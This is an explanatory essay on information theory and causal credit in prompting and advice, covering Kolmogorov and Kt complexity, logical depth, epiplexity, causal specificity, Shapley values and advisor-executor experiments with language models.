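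Yu and colleagues reach more pessimistic conclusions because they study text prompts for any fixed transformer, not one designed to run programs. In their theorems, a prompt very short compared with the answer has little effect on the answer's average codelength per token, because its influence fades as the output grows. A prompt far longer than the question and answer can make the model give the same answer to different questions that have the same length and last token. These theorems concern extreme lengths, and the point at which they start to matter depends on the model. They don't rule out a useful prompt of ordinary length.

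A message that builds an ability has to contain whatever the executor lacks. Qiu and colleagues' transformer can run a program for arithmetic but has no special knowledge of arithmetic, so the prompt has to include the whole program. In the notation of task complexity, C(T_δ | θ) is then about as large as C(T_δ), apart from the fixed length needed to translate between programming languages. A short message can build only something simple in such an executor. If a short message produces a complicated ability, the executor must have supplied the rest. This is hard to apply in practice because there is no estimate for C(T_δ).

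The same accounting explains how an untrained network can be universal and still score 1.1% on grade-school math. Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any reasonably smooth function, given the right soft prompt. They construct the prompt so that the layer imitates kernel regression, which estimates a function at one point by averaging its known values nearby. The prompt therefore contains the information about the function.

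Lewandowski and colleagues also made random networks apply all 1,857 of their rules by training two other networks, one to translate symbols into the random network's input and one to translate its output back into symbols. They conclude that training a language model makes it easier to program but doesn't expand what it can compute. But if the rules had no pattern, specifying one of 249 symbols for every rule would take about 15,000 bits, and the trained translators may have supplied much of that information. In principle, a random network could do grade-school math with the right translators, but they might have to contain most of what pretraining would otherwise have put into the weights.

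## What does the length of a message leave out?

Suppose an executor needs the two prime factors of a 2,048-bit (617-digit) number N. An advisor sends one factor, which takes about 1,024 bits. The executor divides N by it to get the other factor, and the zero remainder confirms the answer. A patient person could do the division by hand. But no publicly known method lets ordinary computers find the factor in a practical amount of time. The best published methods are usually estimated to take about 2¹¹² steps. A billion computers, each doing a billion steps per second, would need about 160 million years.

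The executor needs only trivial skill here, and the advisor did the computation. The length of the message doesn't measure that computation, since 1,024 coin flips would make an equally long message and require no computation. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure it either. A very short program that tries every possible divisor would eventually print the factor, so the complexity of the factor given N is close to zero.

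How much the advisor has to search also depends on what they already know. Someone who made N by multiplying two primes doesn't have to search. Cryptographers call a function like multiplication one-way, because it is easy to compute and hard to undo. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the order of the same data therefore matters for a model with limited computation. The model can work out the product of two primes if it reads the primes first, but if it reads the product first, the primes look almost random.

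### The cost of finding an update

The 208-bit TinyLoRA update also took far more work to find than to send. Morris and colleagues trained its 13 numbers on 7,500 word problems. The model went through the set three times and made four attempts at each problem on each pass, for a total of 7,500 × 4 × 3 = 90,000 graded attempts. They also tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each and kept the best rate. If all 21 runs were full length, the search for an update of this size took 1.89 million attempts.

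A score carries about 0.8 bits on average when the model solves 76% of the problems, and 0.44 bits when it solves 91%. The scores from one run therefore carried at most about 72,000 bits, of which the update could contain no more than 208.

A rough estimate of the computation is also possible. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six. If the attempts averaged 300 tokens, one run took

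8 × 7.6 billion weights × 27 million tokens ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

By the same rule, pretraining Olmo3-7B, a model of similar size, took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, or 150,000 times as many. Finding the update therefore took much more computation than sending 26 bytes, but very little compared with building the model. This supports the view that the model already had most of the ability. With the prime factor, by contrast, the search accounts for nearly all of the computation.

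The program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured leave out running time as well as the computation needed to find the program. A program that stores training examples must repeat the training each time it starts, while one that stores an adapter only has to load the adapter. Storing the examples can take fewer bits because the executor does more computation.

The advisor has to search only once, and afterwards anyone can copy the result with almost no effort. If a million people use the TinyLoRA update, the 90,000 attempts come to less than a tenth of an attempt per person. But a prime factor helps with only one number, so the next number needs a new search. The amount of search therefore matters most when each problem needs its own message.

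### Advice strings

Complexity theory has a precise version of the reusable message, called an advice string. This is an extra input that may depend on a problem's length but not on its content, so the same string must work for every n-bit problem. P/poly is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time with an advice string of polynomial length. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of n. The definition doesn't limit the computation needed to find the string.

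Testing whether a number is prime shows how this works. The Miller–Rabin test combines the number with a candidate value. A prime always passes, and at least three-quarters of the candidates expose a number that isn't prime. A list of 17 random candidates therefore misses any one such number with a probability of at most 1/4¹⁷. There are fewer than 2³² of these numbers with 32 bits, so the chance that the list misses any of them is at most

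2³² / 4¹⁷ = 1/4

Most lists of 17 candidates therefore work for every 32-bit number. Mathematicians have since found that just 2, 7 and 61 are enough. They had to search for that list, but programmers can now copy it without repeating the search.

With advice, a computer can even solve problems that no computer can solve alone. One is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose we number all programs and write the question "Does program n stop?" as a string of n ones, so that there is only one question of each length. The advice for length n can then be a single bit that gives the answer, and the executor only has to read it. P/poly contains this version of the problem because its definition requires only that the right bits exist, even though no computer could act as the advisor.

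Advice can also be much shorter than the answers it provides. Suppose the advisor gives only the number of programs, out of 1,000, that eventually stop. This number is between 0 and 1,000, so it takes ten bits. The executor runs all the programs side by side until that many have stopped, and can then conclude that the rest never will. Ten bits are enough to determine whether each of the 1,000 programs stops, although the wait could be longer than the age of the universe. The executor's computation supplied most of the answers, but it would be odd to say that the executor already had them, because without the ten bits it could not tell when to stop waiting.

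Cryptographers take advice into account when they define security. The definition of a one-way function that Finzi and colleagues use allows the attacker any polynomially long advice string for each input length, reusable on every input of that length. The function must be hard to invert even with the best such string, however much computation it took to find. A factor of one particular N does not count as advice, because it depends on N itself and not just on its length.

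### Superhuman chess from a few hundred bytes

With enough computation, a few bits can also create a new ability. The best-known example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It was given the rules of a game and a network with random weights, but no human games to learn from (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

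For each position, the network estimates the result, v, and gives each move a probability, p. Before choosing a move, the program explores possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has explored less. This search produces a better set of move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and records the result z as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or 1 for a win. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

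(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty for large weights

Reducing (z − v)² improves the network's estimate of who will win. Reducing −Σ π log p, a sum over the possible moves, brings the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better targets. Even random players sometimes win, so an untrained network gets something to learn from, unlike an untrained language model that fails every word problem.

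AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps, with 5,000 specialized processors generating games and 64 training the network. After four hours, it was stronger at chess than Stockfish, a champion program built on human expertise. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its strength can't have come from search speed.

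The chess skill was not in the starting network or the training method either, since Silver and colleagues used essentially the same ones for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained on shogi doesn't play Go well, so each network's skill was specific to its game.

Finzi and colleagues note that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is also short, yet the trained network contains tens of millions of numbers. They argue that the computation produced the information. Shannon's theory and Kolmogorov complexity can't express this, because in both a fixed procedure adds no information beyond its own description.

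Task complexity has the same problem. A short program with unlimited time can play perfect chess by examining every continuation to the end of the game. So C(T_δ), the length of the shortest program without a model, is at most a few thousand bits for chess at any achievable level. The information that a network contains about chess, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), can't be larger than that. By this measure, AlphaZero's trained weights contain almost nothing about chess, even though they let it play well with a minute per move.

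### Combining length and time

Brute force works for any task that has a solution and a way to check it. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, build on a method that Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff developed. A computer runs all possible programs at once, gives a program of length ℓ a share of about 2^(−ℓ) of the time, and checks every output. If some program A solves the problem in T_A steps, this universal search solves it in about

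T ≤ 2^(length of A) × T_A

steps. If A is 30 bits long, the search takes about a billion times as long as running A directly. If A is thousands of bits long, the search is hopeless in practice. But with unlimited time it needs no message and no training. Every checkable ability would then count as already present in every computer.

Achille and Soatto conclude that, for tasks like these, learning makes solutions faster to find instead of making them possible. They prove that the logarithm of the maximum speed-up from training data equals the information the data share with the solution. Forty shared bits could make the search 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times faster.

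The logarithm of the bound above is the length of A plus log₂ T_A. Levin's Kt complexity is the smallest sum of this kind. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines it, rounding the logarithm up, as

Kt(x) = min { length of p + log₂ t : program p prints x in at most t steps }

Doubling the running time therefore counts the same as adding one bit to the program. This is the right exchange rate for blind search, because each missing bit doubles the number of possibilities. Suppose the advisor sends only part of the prime factor and the executor tries every way to complete it. Leaving out the short code and the time for each division, the sum stays the same:

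| Bits sent | Candidates to try | Bits sent + log₂ of candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 1,004 | about 1 million | 1,024 |
| 984 | about 1.1 trillion | 1,024 |
| 0 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 1,024 |

Guessing some of the missing bits doesn't reduce the expected time. Guessing 20 of them makes the remaining search about a million times shorter, but the guess is right only about once in a million tries. Achille and Soatto account for this by dividing the running time by the probability of success. The best published factoring methods are faster, and reduce the logarithm of the time to about 112. The factoring program adds to the length, but the same program works for every number.

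Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, as *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) notes, because we can stop running a program once the logarithm of its running time exceeds the best total found so far. Computing Kt this way can still take exponential time. The survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (October 2026) calls it a long-standing open problem to prove that no polynomial-time method exists.

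Kt gives computation too little weight for practical purposes. Even if AlphaZero's training took 10²⁴ operations, they would add only 80 bits to Kt, as much as ten typed characters. If the software drew its random numbers from a short seed, the trained network's Kt would be little more than the length of the program that trained it.

Charles Bennett's logical depth, from 1988, keeps time separate from length. The depth of a string x is the shortest running time among programs that are close to the minimum length:

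depth_b(x) = min { running time of p : p prints x and length of p ≤ K(x) + b }

K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and b is the number of extra bits allowed. A million 1s are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow, because their shortest program just lists them. AlphaZero's trained weights are probably deep, since the known way to get them from a short description is to repeat the training.

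Depth depends heavily on the choice of b. When b is small, the prime factor of N is deep given N, because a short program has to search for it. Once b reaches about 1,024, the program can contain the factor, and the depth drops to almost nothing. Antunes et al. show that, in general, slight changes in b can change depth drastically.

Depth also obeys what Bennett called a slow growth law. As *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) explains, a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. So if an executor quickly produces something deep after a short message, the depth must have come from the message or from the executor's stored state. It came from the message in the prime factor example, and it comes from the weights in a trained chess network. An executor that has time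 to train can produce the depth itself.

### Information for a limited observer

Finzi and colleagues set a fixed limit on computation instead of converting time into bits. They look for the program that describes a collection of data most economically within a time limit. Its total cost is

length of the program + average bits needed to encode the data using its predictions

The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can learn. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which is what still looks random to that observer. Suppose there are only three programs to choose from (the numbers are made up):

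| Program | Steps needed | Length (bits) | Bits left to encode | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treats the data as random | 10⁴ | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| Uses many learned patterns | 10⁶ | 3,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Runs the rule that produced the data | 10¹⁸ | 200 | 0 | 200 |

With a limit of 10⁵ steps, the epiplexity is 100 bits. It rises to 3,000 bits with 10⁹ steps and falls to 200 with 10¹⁸. An observer with moderate resources has the most to learn, because it can't run the short rule within its step limit and has to rely on patterns instead.

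Finzi and colleagues observed this rise and fall in experiments with cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of cells with values of 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so eight bits specify the rule. When language models had to predict the result of 64 steps of rule 54, epiplexity at first rose with the computation available. Above a certain budget, models that wrote out intermediate rows did better and epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because these models had learned the rule itself.

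They also compared three cellular automaton rules, using rows of 64 cells and 48 steps. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15, so it contained little structure or randomness. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random for them. On rule 54 they kept improving and learned a lot of structure. All three rules are eight bits long and take the same computation to run, so nobody could have predicted from either figure how much there was to learn.

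Another experiment matches the exchange rate in Kt. Finzi and colleagues hid up to five cells of the starting row and trained a model to predict the result of four steps of rule 30. The computation needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the model tried every combination of their values.

Epiplexity also differs from Kt for pseudorandom numbers. A pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. The string has a low Kt because a short, fast program prints it. But someone without the seed can't predict it, so its time-bounded entropy is almost its full length, and its epiplexity, which measures what an observer can learn from it, is close to zero.

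The simplest estimate of epiplexity is almost the same as excess description length, but it mainly adds an explicit limit on the computation for both training and using the model. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate isn't rigorous. A stricter method typically gives figures several times smaller, though the two methods mostly rank datasets similarly. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove only that some data have an epiplexity that grows with the logarithm of their size, whereas their estimates for natural data grow much faster. High epiplexity also doesn't show that the structure in the data is useful for any particular task.

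### Specification cost with a time limit

The inference "few bits, therefore already present" holds only if the executor has too little computation to build the ability after the message arrives. Task complexity can include such a limit, written τ:

C(T_δ | θ, τ) = min { length of P : P reaches score δ using model θ and at most τ steps }

The τ steps include any training the program does, as well as computing the answer. Specification cost is then the number of bits needed to get a given model to show a given behaviour at a given level of performance within τ steps. An ability is latent if a few bits are enough when τ is close to the number of steps the model normally takes to answer. If a few bits are enough only when τ is vastly larger, the executor is creating the ability, and the extra computation is part of the capability cost.

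For chess, a few hundred bytes of rules and a short training program are enough if the executor has thousands of processors for several hours. If it has only an untrained network and one minute per move, the message may have to include something like the trained weights, which are tens of megabytes. If it already has the trained network, it needs hardly any message. A measure of information that accounts for the time limit therefore correctly counts the trained weights as containing a great deal of information about chess.

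The 13-number update mostly passes this test, because the modified model does about the same amount of computation per token as before. But if the update works partly by making the model write longer solutions, some of the improvement comes from extra computation by the executor. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to let the model generate the same number of tokens before and after the update.

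## Who deserves the credit when advice works?

People who accept Wentworth's calculation that a 50-bit password opens a channel that can carry a million bits can still disagree about what the password contributed. "Credit" here means a share in causing the result, not moral merit. Some would give most of the credit to the advisor, some would give most of it to the executor, and others think there is no correct way to divide it.

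The argument for crediting the advisor is that a capable executor can do many different things, and the advisor chooses among them. A model that writes code can repair a security flaw or exploit it. If one sentence of instructions determines which it does, whoever writes that sentence decides what happens. A more capable executor gives the advisor more power, because each message can bring about more. The advisor may also have done the hard part, as when it sends a prime factor that the executor could never have found.

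The argument for crediting the executor is that a password does nothing without the lock and the account behind it. The same characters have no effect on another website, and prompts that work on a trained model get almost nothing out of an untrained one. The counting bound supports this view, because it means the executor must already have had some chance of succeeding with a random message. One participant in the online discussion of Wentworth's question applied the idea to language models, arguing that because a little steering turns a pretrained model into a good assistant, the assistant was already there with a small but not negligible probability. The sender also needs no skill, since a stolen password works as well as one's own.

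On the third view, credit can't be divided between the parties, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a part from its length and a part from its width. If the executor always fails without the message, and the message does nothing without the executor, then removing either one removes the whole effect. Each seems to account for 100% of the result, so these can't be shares of one total. John Stuart Mill held a general version of this view in the nineteenth century. According to *Causal selection in context* (2025), he saw no scientific basis for calling one factor the cause and the others mere conditions.

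### The argument over the password

In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (2023), dr s, a pseudonymous member of the online forum LessWrong, set out to disprove Wentworth's counterexample but ended up accepting it with conditions. In dr s's model, the world is a long string of bits. An agent can observe some of them and set others, and then fixed rules change the string. One possible rule works like a lock, swapping two groups of bits if two other bits match. With a few bits of knowledge, an agent can then control any number of other bits, but only where the world already contains such a lock. dr s left open whether locks could arise without anyone designing them.

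The agent also has to know the rules. A lock in this model, written out in full, needs one instruction for each bit it releases, and each instruction gives the positions of four bits. In a world of 2²⁴ (about 17 million) bits, specifying a position takes 24 bits, so an instruction takes 96. Describing a lock on a million bits this way takes 96 million bits, far more than it releases. But the instructions are all alike, so a loop that repeats one of them a million times takes only about 96 + 20 = 116 bits. In dr s's view, the regularity of physical laws gives people the same kind of leverage.

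A commenter added, and dr s agreed, that the user's own knowledge matters too. Someone who steals a top player's 40-bit login to an online game gains control of huge in-game resources, but can do little with them unless they already know how to play.

In the earlier discussion of Wentworth's question, one participant objected that locks are artificial and that the world as a whole does not work like one. Another answered that small pieces of knowledge often have large effects, and gave the example of knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertilizer and explosives. The reply was that knowing the catalyst helps only someone who also knows that each tank holds the right ingredients, and that making more ammonia requires more of this second kind of knowledge.

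The most useful exchange concerned a button that opens many doors at once. A commenter pointed out that pressing it has a large effect, but the doors can only be all open or all closed. Whoever built the mechanism ruled out every other combination, so the person at the button has only one bit of choice. dr s replied that each door in the password example has its own switch, and that the password gives access to all the switches. The size of an effect is therefore distinct from the number of effects someone can choose between.

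### Triggering and structuring causes

Philosophers use the term causal selection for the choice of which causes to mention in an explanation. In a standard example, a dropped cigarette starts a forest fire. Oxygen was just as necessary, but people blame the cigarette.

*Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of cause. A triggering cause sets off an effect, and a structuring cause explains why the trigger has that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes. In the same way, a prompt triggers an answer, and pretraining is a structuring cause because it made the model respond to such prompts as it does. If a sentence in the prompt makes the model answer in French, the prompt explains why it did so just now, and the training explains why that sentence has this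 effect.

But an advisor can supply a structuring cause as well as a triggering one. If a conversation begins with an instruction to answer everything in French, that instruction is a structuring cause of every later answer, and the user's questions are the triggers. The 13 numbers in a TinyLoRA adapter are also a structuring cause, because they change how the model responds to each new problem.

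*Causal selection in context* discusses another criterion, from the philosopher C. Kenneth Waters. An actual difference maker is a cause that varies among the cases under study, while a potential difference maker could vary but doesn't. When a cell copies genes into RNA, the DNA sequence differs from one copy to the next. The enzyme that does the copying is the same throughout, so Waters counts only the DNA as an actual difference maker.

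By this criterion, the credit depends on which cases we compare. The prompts are the actual difference makers when a thousand people send different prompts to one model, but the models are when one person sends the same prompt to a thousand different models. Lauren Ross, another philosopher, argues that people choose the aim of an explanation, but that the facts then determine which cause serves that aim. *Causal selection in context* replies that the two can't be separated so neatly, because scientists' aims depend partly on the causes they already know how to study and control. This concern seems to apply to language models. Varying a prompt is far cheaper than varying the pretraining, so experiments on prompts are bound to be more common, and prompts may look more important than they are.

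### Switches and dials

Neither Dretske nor Waters quantifies his distinction. James Woodward, who analyses causes by asking what would change if someone intervened on them, proposed a property that comes in degrees, called specificity. A cause is highly specific if it has many possible states and each one produces a different state of the effect. A radio's tuning dial is a more specific cause of what we hear than its on–off switch.

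Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned this into a measurement. The specificity of a cause C for an effect E is the mutual information between them when someone sets C deliberately:

I(Ĉ; E) = Σ p(ĉ) × p(e | ĉ) × log₂ [p(e | ĉ) / p(e)]

The sum covers every pair of cause state c and effect state e. The hat marks an intervention, which excludes correlations that exist only because something else influences both C and E.

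Suppose someone turns a switch on or off with equal probability, and a lamp always turns on or off with it. Knowing the switch's position raises the probability of the lamp's state from 1/2 to 1, so the specificity is log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit. If a dial has ten equally likely positions and each selects a different station, the specificity is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

These figures assume particular probabilities, and Griffiths and colleagues stress that specificity is not well defined without them. If the switch and the dial belong to the same radio, the dial has no effect while the radio is off. Its specificity is then 3.3 bits multiplied by the share of the time that the radio is on:

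| Share of the time the radio is on | Specificity of the switch (bits) | Specificity of the dial (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.47 | 2.99 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.66 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The radio is the same in every row, yet the switch is the more specific cause if people rarely turn the radio on.

Some pairs of causes can't be separated this way. Many corridors have a light switch at each end, and flipping either one turns the lamp on or off. If both are set at random, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is on, so each has a specificity of zero. If either switch stays fixed, the other has a specificity of one bit. The separate figures therefore add up to zero or two bits, although the two switches together have exactly one bit of control over the lamp. This is good evidence that some joint effects have no natural division.

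Biologists have faced a similar problem with embryos. In 1924, Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a small cluster of cells from one salamander embryo into another, which then grew a second head. Later experiments showed that the surrounding cells could already build a head, and that a signal from the transplanted cluster only released this ability. Biologists call such a signal permissive, as opposed to an instructive signal, which would specify what to build.

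Brett Calcott, a philosopher of biology, modelled the difference with a box in which a ball falls through rows of pins into one of four buckets. The ball starts from one of two slots, and the pins have about 3.3 million possible layouts. The slots have a specificity of 0.67 bits for the final bucket, and the pins only 0.26. But the pins have a specificity of about 8.2 bits for how the two slots lead to the buckets. If the slots stand for prompts and the pins for a model's weights, the prompt can be the more specific cause of an answer, while the weights are by far the more specific cause of which answer each prompt produces.

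*On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (2019) replies that we can still tell permissive and instructive causes apart by their influence on the same effect if we use two measures. Bourrat explains in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity* that "specificity" covers at least two ideas and that earlier measures mostly captured one. The other is how closely the states of the cause and the effect match one to one. The variation of information, H(C | E) + H(E | C), measures the mismatch by adding the uncertainty that remains about each once we know the other.

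A faulty dial might have 100 equally likely settings, each of which picks at random between two stations that no other setting can reach. The mutual information between setting and station is 6.6 bits, twice that of the ten-position dial, even though nobody can use the faulty dial to choose a station for certain. Its variation of information is 1 bit, compared with zero for the ten-position dial. A prompt can be like the faulty dial, strongly influencing a model's answers without ever fully determining them.

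### Dividing a score

Game theory offers a more direct way to assign credit. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports a test in which a small model scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with advice from a larger model. The larger model only gives advice here, so we can suppose that it would score zero on its own.

The simplest measure is marginal credit, which is how much the score would fall if one party were missing. The pair scored 41.2 and the executor alone scored 19.7, so the advisor's marginal credit is 21.5 points. The executor's is the full 41.2, because the score would be zero without it. The two credits sum to 62.7 points, which is more than the pair scored.

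The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this double counting. The parties join one at a time, in every possible order, and each one's share is the average of what it adds on joining. The advisor adds nothing if it joins first and 21.5 points if it joins second:

advisor's share = (0 + 21.5) / 2 = 10.75

executor's share = (19.7 + 41.2) / 2 = 30.45

These shares add up to 41.2. The executor gets credit for half of the improvement from the advice, since the advice would have been useless without the executor.

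Now suppose that the advisor could also do the task itself. The solo scores of 30 and 60 are made up:

| Advisor's score alone | Advisor's marginal credit | Executor's marginal credit | Advisor's Shapley share | Executor's Shapley share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 21.5 | 41.2 | 10.75 | 30.45 |
| 30 | 21.5 | 11.2 | 25.75 | 15.45 |
| 60 | 21.5 | −18.8 | 40.75 | 0.45 |

The advisor's marginal credit stays the same because it depends only on how the executor does with and without advice, but everything else changes. In the last row, the executor gets less than half a point, although it carried out the whole task. The two models could have exchanged exactly the same messages in all three cases, which differ only in how the advisor would have done on a test it wasn't given.

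The executor's baseline is just as much a choice. Advice takes extra computation, which the executor could have used to make more attempts. If those attempts had raised its solo score to 30%, the advisor's marginal credit would be 11.2 points and its Shapley share 5.6.

Each factor's share of the credit also depends on how many factors we count. If a password and a lock are both necessary, each gets half. If we describe the same situation with the account behind the lock as a third necessary factor, the password's share falls to a third.

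Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable parties get equal shares, a party that never adds anything gets nothing, and a party's shares in two separate games add up to its share in the combined game. So the division is unique once we accept these conditions and fix the parties and baselines. The third view is right that the facts of a single successful case don't fix the parties and baselines, but a practical question often does. Someone deciding whether to pay for the advisor needs to know that the score would rise by 21.5 points, and doesn't need a fair division of the credit.

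### Steering power and capability

Part of the dispute may arise because "power" can mean either steering power or capability. An advisor's steering power is its control over which outcome occurs. We can measure it by how specific the advisor's messages are to the outcome, with the executor held fixed. An executor's capability is the range of outcomes that some message can get it to reach in a limited time.

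An executor's capability limits the advisor's steering power. If the executor can reach n outcomes and the advisor sends k-bit messages, steering power is at most log₂ n or k bits, whichever is smaller. An advisor with ten-bit messages can choose among 1,024 tasks, but if the executor can do only four, the advisor has at most two bits of steering power. If the executor gets better at those four tasks, that limit stays the same, though much more may depend on the choice. Even a one-bit decision, such as whether to launch a missile, can have large consequences.

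This removes most of the disagreement about the password. Someone who can only decide whether to enter it has at most one bit of steering power, however much the password unlocks, while someone who also writes the million-bit message has up to a million. In both cases, the lock and the channel provide the capability. The advisor can therefore decide what happens even though the executor makes it possible.

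The distinction also explains an example from a related online discussion, in which someone sends a few lines of code to a remote server and starts a superintelligent AI that transforms the world. As one reply pointed out, choosing the AI's goal would take more bits. Without them, the sender causes an enormous change but can't steer the world towards any particular result that wasn't already likely once the AI was running.

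The distinction works much less well when the message contains the solution. An executor that can only copy text can produce any proof the advisor sends it, so the definition above would count it as capable of proving anything. We could exclude this case by requiring the message to be much shorter than the result, but that leaves hard cases such as the prime factor, which is about half as long as the complete answer. Any cut-off would be a convention. A program written into a prompt raises the same difficulty, because the advisor supplies the method but the executor has to be able to follow it.

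Steering power doesn't capture the advisor's contribution in these cases either. If the only outcomes are a right answer and a wrong one, an advisor who sends the prime factor has at most one bit of steering power, whether they spent years finding the factor or copied it from someone's notes, so we have to count search cost separately.

A message can also change what the executor can do later. When Raghavendra and colleagues trained a model on recent news events, everyone who used it afterwards could get answers it couldn't give before. Sending those examples both steered the model and added to its capability. Instructions to practise chess by self-play could do the same for an executor with enough time and processors.

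Finally, the executor may control part of the exchange. In Anthropic's arrangement, the smaller model chooses when to request advice, and in general an executor may ignore advice. An executor that follows advice only half the time and otherwise does nothing is like the radio that is on half the time, so an advisor choosing among ten actions has about 1.7 bits of steering power instead of 3.3.

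## What happens when the advisor or the executor is exchanged?

Dividing the credit for a single success requires conventions about which parties to count and what baseline to use, but researchers can replace one party and see how the result changes. They have changed the executor while keeping the advisor, changed the advisor while keeping the executor, and replaced the advice with noise.

If the advice only selects something the executor can already do, a much weaker advisor should do almost as well, unless the right message is hard to find. Replacing the executor should matter a great deal, because this kind of advice can't help an executor that lacks the ability. If the advice instead supplies the solution or the method, a weaker advisor should be of little use. Any executor that can follow instructions should benefit, and those that know least should benefit most.

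Testing with random messages is more informative when they help than when they don't. If they help about as much as real messages, the content of the real ones can't have contributed much. If they don't help, the content mattered, but it may only have selected an ability the model already had. For example, random strings almost never unlock a password-protected ability, even though the password only selects it.

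Changing the executor has a similar weakness. If the same advice helps ten language models, the advice may contain the method, or the models may all have learned the same ability from similar pretraining text.

### The same advisor with different executors

In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models, including one with seven billion weights, to advise larger models such as GPT-4o mini. For each problem, the advisor writes several versions of its advice and the executor answers with each of them. GRPO then updates only the advisor's weights, making the more successful versions more likely. Asawa and colleagues trained the advisors with cheap executors, then paired the trained advisors with stronger ones.

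One task was to translate Kalamang, a language with very little written text, into English. The executor received each sentence together with translations of similar fragments. The score, chrF, measures from 0 to 100 how closely the characters of a translation match those of a reference, and a human expert reaches 51.6. The advisor learned from 200 examples with GPT-4o mini as its executor. On 50 new examples, it had these effects:

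| Executor | Score alone | Score with advice | Gain | Share of the gap to the human expert closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 | 12.7 | 69% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 | 4.9 | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 1.6 | 30% |

The starting scores differ by 13 points, but the scores with advice are all within three points of each other. We would expect this if the advice supplies most of what a good translation needs. This explanation also fits another experiment, in which Asawa and colleagues trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights to translate Kalamang directly and raised its score from 31.2 to 42.4. A small model can therefore learn to translate almost as well as the advised GPT-4o mini, and the advice may often have contained most of the translation. Scoring the advisor's own translations would show how much the executor adds.

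Asawa and colleagues think that the advice filled in knowledge that GPT-4o mini lacked and GPT-5 mostly had. But during training the advisor received only a similarity score for each attempt, which is a slow way to learn vocabulary. The advisor may instead have learned to use the translated fragments better. In that case, training elicited an ability from the advisor, which then passed the results to an executor that couldn't produce them alone.

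The results on tax problems look different. The executor had to calculate what a person owes from a tax profile and the full filing instructions, then revise its answer after receiving advice on its first attempt. The advisor raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini, its executor during training, from 64.8% to 76.8%, and that of the stronger GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%. The two models started at nearly the same accuracy, so room to improve doesn't explain GPT-5.2's larger gain. GPT-5.2 seems to have made better use of the advice, which supports attributing more of the improvement to the executor. However, with only 25 test problems, GPT-5.2's gain of 18.4 points amounts to fewer than five problems, and the difference between the two models' gains to fewer than two.

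In a third task, the executor had to fix bugs in a Python library in as few steps as possible. Advice from a single advisor cut the average number of steps from 19.1 to 14.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 31.7 to 26.3 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 8.1 to 7.1 for GPT-5, while the share of bugs fixed stayed about the same. (Gemini 3 Pro's reduction was 17%. The paper's abstract gives it as 24.6%, which is the figure for Flash.) In one example, the untrained advisor wrote a four-part plan with a guess at the fix. After training, it just told the executor to search the code for the word "statistics". All these models can already run such a search, so the advisor was choosing a good first step from things they could do, and the advice works across executors because they share that ability.

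The same method did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's performance on MATH-500. Asawa and colleagues say this is because there was nothing for the advisor to learn that the executor hadn't already learned.

### The same executor with different advisors

The gains depended on training the advisor. Advice from an untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on the tax problems from 64.8% to 52.0% and did not change GPT-4o mini's Kalamang score. In the bug-fixing task, it reduced the number of steps even more than the trained advisor, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed only 52.6% of the bugs instead of 61.2%. The gains therefore can't come just from receiving some advice or from having a second attempt. The choice of advisor model mattered less than the training. On Kalamang, a trained Llama advisor with eight billion parameters brought GPT-4o mini's score to 42.5.

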